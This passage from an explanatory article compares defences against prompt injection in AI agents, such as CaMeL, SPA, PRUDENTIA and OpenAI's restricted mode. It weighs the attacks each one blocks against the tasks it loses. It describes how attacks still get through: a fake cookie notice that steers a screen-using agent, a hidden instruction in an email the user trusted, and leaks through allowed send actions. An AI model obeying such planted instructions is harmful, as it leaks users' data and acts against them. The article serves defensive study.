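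OpenAI released the setting to organisations in February 2026 and to personal accounts in June. It designed the setting for a small group, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and says most users don't need it. Administrators can choose which connected apps, and which actions in those apps, remain available. If they allow an action that can send mail to outsiders, data can presumably leak again that way, so a company shouldn't lower its environmental score just because the mode is on.

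### Do restrictions make the agent useless?

Agents are useful because they can read outside material and act on it. A restriction strong enough to stop an attacker may therefore also stop much of the agent's useful work, and the measured losses are large.

| System and test | Successful attacks | Tasks completed | Tasks completed in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL on AgentDojo | 0 of 629 | 29.9% | 60.8% with SecureClaw, a rival defence |
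| SPA on AgentDojo | 0.0% | 29.0% | 53.0% with SPA's data-flow rules off |
| SPA on linked requests | 0.2% | 35.3% | 62.5% with SPA's data-flow rules off |

The CaMeL figures come from *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing system. Its test required adapting CaMeL's published software, which may have made CaMeL perform worse than its designers intended. Kolluri and colleagues put the loss in completed tasks at up to 30 percent on AgentDojo, citing the original papers on CaMeL and FIDES, a related design. How much CaMeL reduces task completion probably depends a lot on the model and on how well somebody has written the rules for each tool.

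In SPA, a 2026 successor to CaMeL, the planner writes one complete plan for each request, and a checking program approves or rejects the plan before any tool runs. The planner can't try again after a rejection. SPA also stores results with their security labels, so an untrusted invoice is still untrusted when the user asks about it the next day. Turning on the data-flow rules lowered SPA's AgentDojo score by 24 percentage points, mainly because the rules rejected plans that used outside data in an important action. Many ordinary tasks use outside data this way. For example, paying a new supplier's invoice requires using information written on it.

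Planning in advance also greatly reduces the performance of agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner prepare for every screen the agent might meet, such as a cookie notice or a failed click. The average plan grew to 213 lines, compared with 52 for CaMeL on AgentDojo, and the agent kept at most 57 percent of the performance of the strongest models. An attacker could still use a fake cookie notice to steer the agent into the wrong branch of its plan, so the restriction didn't secure the data that the plan relied on.

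Some tasks don't fit the design at all. If the office worker asks the agent to start on the list of jobs her manager emailed her, the planner would have to read the email to know what to plan. *Twin Agent* (2026) describes this as a general limit of strict separation, since the planner can't use anything the agent discovers along the way. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) proposes a partial remedy, which is to let the reader pass the planner only a few restricted types of data. That helps when the planner needs an email's category, but not when it needs the manager's list.

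Kolluri and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, reply that these comparisons are unfair to the restricted agents. The tests stop a restricted agent when it breaks a rule, but let the unrestricted agent do anything without approval. In real use, many companies would have a person approve the unrestricted agent's important actions. When Kolluri and colleagues counted those approvals, even basic data-flow rules reduced them by a factor of up to 1.5 with no loss of completed tasks. Their own agent, PRUDENTIA, is given the rules and plans around them, which reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.9 compared with FIDES. With fewer requests, people should also be less likely to approve actions by habit, although the researchers didn't test how people responded.

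PRUDENTIA avoids some of those approval prompts by letting the user declare an email trustworthy. If the email lists ten jobs, the office worker would approve it once instead of approving ten actions. But if it also contains a hidden instruction, the agent will trust that too, so one careless approval would do more damage than it would with an ordinary prompt.

The objection is strongest for an assistant that has to do everything in one session. The office worker could have her mail summarised in a session with no outward channel, then use the email tool in a new session that reads no outside mail. She would lose little when she only wants a summary, but for the jobs in her manager's email she would have to type the instructions herself or accept a higher risk.
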